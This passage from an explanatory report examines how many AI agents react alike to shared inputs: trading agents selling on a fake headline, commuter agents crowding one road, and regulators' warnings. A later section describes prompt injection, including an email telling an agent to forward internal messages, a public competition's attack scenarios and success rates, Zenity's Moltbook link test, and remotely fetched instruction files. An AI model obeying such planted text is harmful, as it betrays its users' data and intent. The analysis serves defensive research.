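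There is better evidence that the models would sell everything in one order, because they chose to do so in the test. But the test may have encouraged this, since the models were asked for a single order for a single stock and had no way to look anything up. An agent with a search tool could have looked for an SEC announcement, and a broker's software could have spread the sale over several hours.

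The simulation also assumes that nearly every agent gets the headline at the same moment. Most of the systems the researchers reviewed take in news, but they may use different feeds or check them at different intervals. The simulation is good evidence that a few hundred similar agents could crash a small stock, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is for a given company on a given day.

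### Agents that did not sell on bad news

Agents responded very differently to bad headlines in a benchmark published in November 2026. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had agents trade 56 large US stocks in replays of the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agents made decisions after every fifth trading day, and their orders went through at the next morning's opening price. For each stock, the prompt included recent price movements and up to three real news stories, each with its age and whether another source had confirmed it.

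To measure the effect of the headlines, Wang hid the news and repeated the replays for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had sold in 77% and 100% of cases after the invented SEC investigation. The table shows how often the two models sold a stock they owned.

| | Stocks with recent bad news | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines shown | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Headlines hidden | 31.2% | 23.7% |

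The agents sold stocks with bad news more often than other stocks even when they couldn't see the news, presumably because the price had fallen. A comparison of matched runs put the effect of the headlines on sales of these stocks at 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 4.5). The agents did pay some attention to the news, since they gave it as the reason for 29% of their decisions.

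Timing probably explains much of the contrast. In the benchmark, the bad news could be up to three days old and the price had usually already reacted, so the headline added little to what the price showed. In the earlier test, the headline could arrive while the price was flat, when it was the only sign of trouble. Both experiments used Luna and Gemini, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast.

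The benchmark also counted any negative new fact, including an analyst's downgrade, whereas the invented headline suggested accounting fraud. The benchmark's agents had 56 stocks to consider, while those in the earlier test had one. All of these conditions changed together, so the two studies can't show how much each one mattered. Giving the same agent the same report after one minute, one hour and one day would isolate the effect of timing.

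The benchmark's agents did sell in large numbers when the whole market fell. In the crash of early 2020, their average share of money in stocks fell from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point, less than five weeks later. Headlines made little difference either. The share fell from 90% to 11% in the runs with news and from 95% to 8% in the runs without it. Market data was therefore enough to push separate agents in the same direction, though over weeks.

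A companion study found agents acting alike in the opposite direction. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Jackson Wang (2026) tested what agents did after 409 occasions when bad news came out and a stock fell by at least 3% in a day. Neither agent owned any shares beforehand. When they knew the company's name, the Gemini agent bought the stock in 96% of cases and the Luna agent in 72%. The agents had worked through a series of questions, including whether the fall was larger than the news justified, which may have encouraged them to look for bargains.

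The same models may therefore sell in the first minutes after a report and buy once the price has fallen. If some agents in a market were selling and others buying, the buyers could soften a crash that the sellers had started, but how much would depend on when they bought. The agents in the companion study waited until the next morning, which would be too late for a crash lasting only a few minutes.

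### Chatbots that are asked about false stories

Chatbots have often handled falsehoods better than these trading agents did. In the August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard described earlier, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and people see those without choosing to ask a chatbot.

A person who asks about a suspicious story has already raised the possibility that it's false, and a chatbot with a search tool can look for a correction. A trading agent receives a headline as evidence for another decision, when the price may be about to move. NewsGuard also had to know that its test stories were false before using them, so somebody had already checked them. The result is encouraging for older falsehoods, but it doesn't show how chatbots would respond in the first few minutes after a false story appears.

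### Agents trading real money

AI agents already trade for many small investors. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts. It had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The 1,500 agents that crashed the deeper simulated market would equal about 1% of that number. Since July 2026, customers across the United States have also been able to let their agents trade options. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents manage, which stocks they own or what news they read.

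In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. That same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents on brokers' platforms, including whether the agents might herd.

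There appears to be no documented case of deployed AI agents trading together in response to the same report. The 2013 AP hoax is the nearest precedent, but the automated systems that sold then were older trading programs. A case involving AI agents could be hard to recognise, because a broker can see an agent's orders without knowing which headline prompted them.

Records from working agents could help fill that gap. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two fleets with thousands of agents over six months. The agents' owners chose the settings, wrote the strategies and supplied the money, so the agents differed in ways that the simulated ones did not. To find a joint reaction in such records, researchers would need to match the time of each trade with the news in that agent's context, then compare those trades with trades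 by agents that hadn't received the same news.

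## Market commentary and public forecasts

In the crash simulations, hundreds of agents sold on a headline about an investigation that didn't exist. If the investigation had been real, the same sales would have moved the price towards the shares' new value. Acting together on common information can help if the information is right.

Accurate information can backfire when the action it recommends loses value if everyone takes it. A stock has one true value, so all the traders who know it should buy when the price is below it. But if every driver follows a correct tip about an empty road, the road fills up. Researchers tested both situations in 2026, one team with simulated traders and the other with simulated commuters.

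### Traders who share an accurate estimate

Ross and colleagues, who derived the correlation floor, also simulated a market for a single stock. The stock's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. In each round, every AI trader saw the current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, then chose how many shares to buy or sell. The other participants were "noise traders", who bought and sold at random.

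After each round, the price changed by

Δ*P* = *δ* × (shares bought − shares sold) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of traders and *δ* is larger in a thinly traded market. Because of the division by *N*, the price responds to the average order and not to the total. This differs from the fake-headline simulation, in which every extra agent added selling pressure.

The researchers gradually replaced noise traders with AI traders, using one model at a time and five runs per setting. The tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as the share of AI traders grew. With only AI traders, the error after the price had settled was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

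The order of the models matched how strongly they reacted to a wrong price. For each dollar of difference between price and value, Gemini traded about 1.51 shares, Haiku 1.25 and Sonnet 1.15. If every trader buys *λ* shares for each dollar by which the price is too low, one round changes the gap to

new gap = (1 − *δλ*) × old gap.

If *δ* is 0.2, a $20 gap shrinks in one round to about $14 with Gemini's *λ* and to about $15.40 with Sonnet's. The traders can all buy at once without harm because they see the new price in the next round and buy less as the gap closes.

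By the same formula, an accurate estimate could still make a price less accurate. In a much thinner market, with *δ* at 1.5, the Gemini traders would turn a price $20 too low into one about $25 too high. Ross and colleagues note that AI traders reduced the average error but made the market's most unstable moments worse.

### Eight commentaries that contradicted the estimate

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every AI trader's context in every round. In the control runs, the commentary was generic and mixed. One item might mention worried analysts and another good earnings. In the other runs, all eight items described the estimate of the stock's value as 25% to 30% too high, though it was as accurate as before.

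When all the AI traders read the same generic commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The shared input did no harm when it did little to sway them in any one direction.

With the misleading commentary, adding AI traders increased the tracking error instead of reducing it. In a market of only AI traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Directional accuracy, the share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value, fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

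These accuracy figures may make the traders look more resistant to the commentary than they were, because a trader that fully accepted it would still place many correct orders. Suppose the stock is worth $120 and the price is $100. A trader that believes the $120 estimate is 25% to 30% too high will value the stock at $92 to $96, and will sell when it should buy. But the same trader would be right to sell at $125 and to buy at $90.

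The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so a trader might have sold because of the claim or because of the instruction. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the runs with the claim alone and with the instruction alone. Each condition had only three runs, so "five to seven times" is a rough figure, but the direction of the effect is fairly secure because all three models got much worse.

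The simulated traders were also in an unusually difficult position because they had no company accounts to consult, the price they saw came largely from their own trades, and nobody else in the market knew the true value. In the fake-headline simulation, value traders bought more as the price fell, which slowed the fall. In this simulation, once AI traders had replaced all the noise traders, every participant had read the same misleading commentary and nobody was left to trade against the AI traders.

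### A forecast about other drivers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a situation in which agents do best by making different choices. Fifty agents commute to the same business district every morning by one of two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* commuters choose a road, the trip on it takes

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

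An almost empty road takes about 20 minutes, and a road that carries nearly everyone takes about 100. If *p* is the share of commuters on one of the roads, the average trip takes

60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes,

which is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the commuters split evenly.

Each agent was a separate instance of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its context contained the rules, a phrase about how much it minded delays, and its own road and travel time on each of the last five days. In some runs, every agent also received the same traffic broadcast. The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 60 days each time.

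| Daily broadcast | Agents changing road each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 66% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | about 70% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip and a warning that others may follow it | 7% | 95 minutes |

The tip alone worked well, since about half of the agents followed it on a typical day and both roads carried similar traffic. The warning added one sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road, day after day.

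Any agent on the crowded road could have shortened its trip by switching. When 47 agents take one road and three take the other, the crowded trip takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switches alone becomes the fourth on the quiet road and arrives in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The agents rarely switched, and those that did usually returned to the crowded road the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every run.

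The agents' written reasons suggest that they were trying to outguess one another. In one run, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its choice, but they fit what the agents did. Almost none of them took the recommended road, apparently because each expected the others to take it.

### Swinging between roads without a broadcast

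Average trips were just as long when the agents received no broadcast. In one run, the agents began with a random split of 21 to 29 between the two roads. The next day the split was 29 to 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, but only two of the 21 on the other road did, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly all of them changed roads every morning, and the traffic jam moved with them.

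The agents acted in sync because they shared a road. Once 48 agents had sat in the same jam, their personal histories contained the same bad day, and they responded to it in the same way. After a few more days, most of the histories were almost identical. The commuters' contexts became more alike because each agent's record held only five days and all of them were living through the same events. Shared headlines had no such effect on the two conversations in the earlier example of the cook and the trader.

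Correlation explains the long trips. If each agent uses each road half of the time and the pairwise correlation between agents is *ρ*, the average trip takes

60 + 40 × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*] minutes.

If fifty agents each tossed a coin, their choices would have a correlation of 0 and the average trip would take 60.8 minutes. The measured average of 96 minutes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9.

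With the warning, the trips were almost as long, but a day-to-day correlation could fail to show the problem at all, because agents that hardly ever change roads have almost no variation to correlate. An observer would have to check both how the agents were divided between the roads and whether they moved together.

### Warning only some of the agents

The warning became useful when only some agents received it. Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning and the tip to some agents in a group of 20 and gave the others yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody had the warning, 65 when five agents had it, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, the average was lowest when 12 agents had the warning, which is also about a quarter of the group.

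A short calculation shows why. About 70% of agents that saw yesterday's travel times chose the road that had been quieter, which was somewhat too many. Only about 4% of the warned agents chose it. If *x* is the share of agents with the warning, the traffic splits evenly when

0.70(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x* = 0.50,

which gives an *x* of about 0.30. The calculation assumes that each group keeps behaving as it did on its own. In fact, the traffic was less even than this predicts, so it explains the general pattern better than the exact numbers. Warning a quarter of the agents also did no better than giving everybody the tip without the warning.

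The agents responded more to the current broadcast than to their past. When the researchers replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times on day 31, 96% to 100% of the agents took the quieter road and jammed it. Within a few days, the average trip had fallen to around 70 minutes. When the researchers instead introduced the warning on day 31, no agent chose the quieter road that day.

Telling the agents how long both trips had taken helped only slightly while the warning remained. The average trip fell from 95 to 86 minutes, and only 13% of agents took the quieter road on a typical day. One rewording of the warning left the agents stuck, while another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes.

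### Other models, and models that reason first

The warning had a much smaller effect on two other models. It lengthened the average trip by about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents got stuck on one road. But these agents had less room to get worse, because only about a quarter of them followed the tip even without the warning. With the warning, 13% did. Their choices also varied less from day to day with the warning, which offset much of the extra crowding.

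Letting the model reason before answering had mixed results. With reasoning on, warned GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes, compared with about 92 without it, and none of the groups got stuck. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did worse with reasoning. Without it, Luna agents moved towards the crowded road when warned but didn't get stuck. At the default setting, which includes reasoning, they got stuck in all ten runs, including the five in which they had only the tip. In those five, they apparently worked out without a warning that others might follow the tip.

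The prompt may have encouraged this kind of thinking, because every version asked the agent to consider how other drivers might react. The agents also had only two identical roads to choose from, whereas a real commuter could leave earlier or take the train. The experiment shows that a single sentence can make many instances with different personal histories act alike, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and its settings.

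### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online and put them in 12 groups of 20. Faster trips earned a larger bonus, up to £2. The six groups shown the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes per trip, and the six shown the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Twenty people choosing by coin toss would have averaged 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents given the same two broadcasts averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

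On average, the people followed the tip about half of the time, but many had stable habits rather than choosing at random. Some nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it. With the warning, 98 of 100 AI agents followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten, but only 11 of 120 people did. The variety among people probably helped to keep the roads balanced, although the experiment didn't test that directly. The comparison is also imperfect because the human and AI groups played at different times and only the people could earn money.

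Another 240 people shared the roads with AI agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning. The people knew that some of the players were AI, but not how many.

| AI agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | AI agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

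As the number of agents grew, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people took it 91% of the time. That made traffic more even, but five people could not balance 15 agents that nearly all used the same road. The group average also doesn't show that the agents' trips were almost twice as long as the people's. If the agents had been driving for customers, those customers would have had longer trips than the people who chose for themselves.

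### False commentary and a self-defeating forecast

The market commentary was wrong from the start, and an independent valuation of the stock could have shown that the estimate was accurate. The traffic warning, by contrast, was a reasonable forecast, since about 70% of agents that saw only yesterday's travel times did choose the quieter road. It became false because every agent received it. A fact-checker could have correctly approved the forecast before the broadcast, and the agents would still have ended up in the jam.

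Both texts affected how the agents interpreted the rest of their contexts. In the threshold model described earlier, an instance adds a shared input to its other evidence, so strong opposing evidence can cancel it. But traders read in the misleading commentary that they should distrust their best evidence. The warning gave commuters a reason to expect an empty road to become congested, so the travel times that should have persuaded them to switch could seem to confirm the warning.

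This may be why private information had so little effect on the commuters, although it guided the AI traders in the Federal Reserve experiments. Those traders had a signal with a stated accuracy, and their prompt contained no reason to doubt it. A commuter's record of five slow trips was also true, but the commuter could not be sure from it what the other drivers would do the next morning.

Participants who react differently can limit the damage in either case. People who took the quiet road shortened the average trip and benefited themselves. An informed trader could have profited by buying shares that the misled traders were selling too cheaply, which would have pushed the price back up. Neither can happen when every participant reads the same text and responds in the same way.

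### What regulators have said and what they have measured

Financial regulators began to warn about common models and data before these experiments appeared. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI could lead traders to take "increasingly correlated positions" and to act alike when markets were under stress. It gave three possible causes: reliance on a few widely available models, reliance on the same data sets, and convergence on similar model designs.

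The committee also saw possible benefits. AI could bring new information into prices faster, and investment managers might use it to offer more customised products, which would make portfolios less alike. The committee cited an argument by one of its members, Jonathan Hall, that a market of autonomous AI traders could process information more efficiently than one of human traders but cope less well with shocks. This fits the simulations by Ross and colleagues, in which the traders brought the price closer to its true value when they had only their estimate to guide them, but pushed it far away when they all read the same false commentary.

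In 2026 the Bank's warnings became more specific to AI agents. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a committee of Parliament in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Breeden warned that agents could react in unison and gave "the same prompts or triggers" as a possible cause. Breeden added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and suggested that markets might need controls that could halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

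The concern continued in November, when Hall warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that common technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system. Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) that the committee had also examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information.

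These statements describe what could happen, and regulators have few measurements to compare with them. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of the Board's members. The Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, ran the survey in early 2025 and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected data on how firms used AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI was making market participants act alike. Some of those few asked firms to rank the risk of herding from common data and models, which measures firms' opinions rather than their trading.

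A regulator could start by counting the firms that use the same data, but that would measure only how widely the data is shared. The traders in Ross and colleagues' study all shared one estimate, and their markets worked better as a result. They also all read the same generic commentary, which did no harm. To distinguish these cases from the dangerous one, a regulator would also need to know how much a given text changed the traders' orders and whether the text was right.

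In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to compare how the two kinds of manager interpret information and allocate money, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated.

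## Text planted on the web to steer AI agents

The false commentary in the market simulation included an instruction to trade on a lower figure. Ross and colleagues wrote that instruction and put it in every trader's context themselves. On the open web, anyone can publish a page containing an instruction and wait for AI agents to read it.

Prompt injection is text planted in content an AI reads, written so that the AI follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. An agent comes across this instruction when its user wants a summary of the inbox. If the injection works, the agent treats the planted request like one from its user and sends the messages out. Whoever wrote the email needs no particular victim in mind, because one email can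 go to a thousand inboxes.

The reporter who wrongly announced the port closure wasn't writing for AI assistants, so the story's effect depended on each assistant's task. The cook's assistant might change a menu, while the trader's might sell shares. Someone who writes an injection is writing for AI readers and chooses the action in advance. If the text works, both assistants take that action, even if it has nothing to do with menus or shares. But the writer can't see either assistant's context, so the wording has to work both after forty messages about menus and among pages of share prices.

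### What a planted text needs

To move many agents at once, a planted text needs many readers, it has to work in many different contexts, and the action has to be one that the agents are able to take. The number of agents that act is roughly

agents × share that read the text × share of readers able to act × share of those that follow it.

Suppose someone plants text on a page about the Rotterdam strike that tells AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails, and 20% of 10,000 assistants retrieve the page. If a quarter of those 2,000 have access to email, and 5% of that quarter follow the instruction, 25 assistants forward emails. If the instruction is only to open another web page, which nearly all 2,000 can do, the same 5% comes to about 100 assistants. The instruction's reach is the share of assistants that read it, here 20%. Its pull is close to the share of able readers that follow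 it, here 5%, because hardly any assistant would take these actions otherwise.

Actions that do serious damage usually need access that many agents lack. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, applies Willison's list of what makes an agent dangerous in this way: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send information out. Personal assistants built on OpenClaw often have all three.

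### A competition to hijack agents

The security company Gray Swan AI held a public prompt injection competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

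Each of the 41 scenarios began with an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent. The participant could write in only one place, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

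Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final count left out four trial scenarios. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the remaining 37 and against Gemini in all 37.

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of 272,000). Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on the chance that a deployed instance obeys a planted text, because their participants had advantages that the author of a web page lacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen their models' inputs and outputs.

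Two other features of the competition lowered the success rate. Participants could watch how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack, so many attempts were experiments. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The rule about hiding the attack also excluded many cases in which the agent obeyed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. An attacker who wants thousands of agents to act at once may not care whether users find out afterwards.

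### Why transfer matters more than the average

The 3.2% figure also averages effective texts with ineffective ones, and an attacker would plant only an effective one. Suppose 100 texts have an average success rate of 3%. If each text works in a different 3% of contexts, planting any one of them steers 300 out of 10,000 readers. If three of the texts work in every context and the other 97 never work, the average is still 3%, but planting one of those three steers all 10,000. An attacker could find those three by testing the texts beforehand.

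Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks carried over between models by rerunning 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least resistant, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop a text against the most resistant model available and expect it to work on many others. Using models from several companies would offer limited protection against such a text.

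The reruns used the same conversations as before, so they show transfer between models but not between contexts. The best evidence for transfer between contexts comes from a search for successful attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all built by one participant on one template. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved assistants that use software tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, so the template must have worked on at least two of these kinds of agent.

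That is still far from one text that works everywhere. The 63 attacks differed slightly from one another, whereas an ordinary web page shows every reader the same wording. A scenario also counts towards the 21 if the template worked there even once. The 21 scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and the 63 successes cover at most a third of them.

### How well current models resist

The models in the competition date from 2025, and some newer ones resist these attacks much better. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had transferred well between models. Such texts could affect many agents at once. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

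| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The same planted page could therefore have almost no effect on people who use one model and a large effect on people who use another.

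The rate for a single attempt matters most when each instance reads a planted page once. In the tests of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. In 23% of the runs, Anthropic's filters passed the task to an older model, as they would for a customer, and one of the five successful attacks was against that model. At a rate of 0.07%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would probably steer one agent or none, while a page read by a million instances would steer about 700. But 0.07% is again an average over many texts. If all five successes came from one text, its success rate would be much higher.

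The figures may also overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because participants in the competitions had never attacked it directly. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse against attacks written specifically for them. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. On the other hand, the tests left out the protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to many of its products.

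In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reported in July that its latest models did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer revealed much about them. It therefore trained an AI model, GPT-Red, to look for new attacks. Since its September tests, Anthropic has released a newer model, Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### A harmless link on Moltbook

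Competitions and benchmarks use prepared conversations, but the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to real people who had set them up in different ways. When the site had about 150,000 agents, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, observed that they had "their own unique context, data, knowledge, tools, instructions" and were all connected to one shared scratchpad (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*).

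In early 2026, the security firm Zenity ran a field test on the site, described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Zenity published posts linking to a harmless page of its own, which recorded every visitor's internet address. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 different addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72.

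The test shows that strangers' posts can lead agents on many separate machines to take the same small action. It doesn't show that 1,000 agents did so, because two agents in the same home can share an internet address, and an agent on a laptop can use several in a week. Zenity's conclusion refers to "hundreds" of agents. The posts also varied, so the visitors hadn't all read the same text. The visits didn't come all at once, and 1,600 in a week averages fewer than ten an hour.

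It's hard to tell from these figures how strongly the posts influenced the agents that read them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026). If all of them had been active during Zenity's test, 1,000 visitors would be about 0.5% of them. But most of those agents probably never saw the posts. Automated cryptocurrency adverts filled the main forum, and Zenity estimated that a new post stayed near the top for only five to ten minutes. If agents check the site every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, between a sixth and a third of them would see such a post. Agents that check less often are less likely to see it.

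Some agents also published their own variations of Zenity's posts, which resembles the copying on the German wikis. A planted text can therefore reach readers who never saw the original.

Following a link is also a mild request. An agent might open one because the post looks relevant, so a visit doesn't prove that the agent mistook the post for an order. A control post with an ordinary link would have shown how many visits to expect anyway. The test measured only a harmless request. Zenity argues that a malicious author could have used the same method for something far more harmful, which may be true for some agents. When the researchers tested posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, the agents largely ignored crude injections.

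### The file that agents fetched on a schedule

Moltbook's agents also routinely fetched and followed the scheduled file described earlier, whereas a post had to compete for their attention. Of the web inputs discussed so far, this file most resembles the tariff, which sends an identical signal to home batteries. Every agent fetched the same file from the same address, and its standing instructions already told it what to do with the contents. Anyone who could edit the file would therefore not need to get a model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction, as someone who plants a web page must.

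The agents still don't all receive a change at once. The original instruction set an interval of at least four hours between fetches, while Zenity later described a default of 30 minutes. If 30,000 agents fetched the file at scattered times and somebody changed it, about 1,250 would pick up the new version in the first ten minutes with a four-hour interval, compared with 10,000 with a 30-minute interval. If the new version specified a time to act, as a tariff specifies the hour when electricity becomes cheap, agents that fetched it at different times could still act together.

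In ordinary use, the file coordinated when agents visited the site more than what they did there. In the version Zenity read, the instructions were to check direct messages every time and the feed every few hours. Agents could browse whenever they liked and post when they had something to share, and the file was, by its own description, a reminder and not a strict rule. Thousands of agents could read it and act quite differently, depending on their interests and what they found on the site. A more specific instruction would leave less room for this variation.

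A home battery also can't judge whether a price is sensible, whereas a model may refuse a harmful instruction even in a file it has been told to follow. The resistance figures above don't show how often it would refuse, because they come from tests where the model hadn't been told to follow the instruction's source. The site's owner could measure this safely by adding a harmless request to the file and counting the agents that carry it out.

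An agent can also retain an instruction after leaving the page where it read it. Irregular warns that an OpenClaw agent, which can edit its own checklist, might copy a malicious post into that checklist and later treat it as its owner's wish. Ma reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described a slower version of the risk, in which an agent could store several harmless-looking fragments in its memory at different times and later combine them into an instruction.

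### After Willison's warning

On 30 January 2026, Willison warned about a malicious owner or an intruder, but weeks later, published copies of Moltbook's instructions still relied on the scheduled file. On 17 February, a security audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated as high risk a published copy of Moltbook's "skill", the package of instructions that connects an agent to the site. The audit found that the skill had agents download new versions of their own instruction files from Moltbook and overwrite the old ones, so a changed file could also alter how an agent behaved on later visits.

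Moltbook has changed owners since the warning. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta announced the purchase on 10 March. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reports that Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, and his business partner, Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI laboratory. A large public company has more to lose than a new start-up from abusing its users' agents, and it has more resources to keep intruders out. But the sale didn't in itself reduce the power of whoever controls the file. Irregular points out that a change by the site's maintainer, or by someone who has taken over the maintainer's channel, could spread to all the connected agents.

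Nine days after Meta's announcement, an audit by the security company Snyk (2026) found that a published copy of the skill still told agents to fetch and follow remote instruction files. None of these assessments reports anyone using the file to misdirect agents.

*Molt Skills*, a listing on ClawHub, a public registry of OpenClaw skills, includes an automated safety scan of another copy of the skill. The scan covered the skill but not the remote file that agents fetch from Moltbook's website. ClawHub recommends that users treat this file as untrusted until they have reviewed it. They would have to review it again each time their agent fetched it, because its contents can change.

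## How far the inverter comparison holds, and which grid repairs carry over

Few people are likely to review Moltbook's file every time their agent fetches it, so a safeguard has to work without them. Solar inverters also need safeguards that work without people, because they respond to a fault within milliseconds. Some of the repairs engineers made to inverters may also suit AI agents, but only where the two problems share the features the repair depends on.

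### The comparison as an argument

The comparison between inverters and AI instances amounts to a short argument:

1. One event reaches many units in different strengths or forms.
2. The units share a way of responding that ignores most of those differences.
3. Many of the units therefore act together.

For inverters, the evidence supports both premises. In the Blue Cut and Odessa events, inverters at sites with quite different disturbances stopped supplying power at the same time. But most of the Blue Cut faults caused no loss of solar output, so a shared response doesn't make every fault harmful.

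AI instances clearly receive shared inputs in different forms. One assistant gets the whole Rotterdam report, another gets a sentence from a summary, and many get nothing. It's less certain that they respond alike. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, always sold on the invented SEC investigation but hardly reacted to the older headlines in the later benchmark. An engineer can look up an inverter's trip setting, but whether AI instances respond alike depends on the text, the model and the timing, so someone has to test it each time.

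### Where the comparison holds

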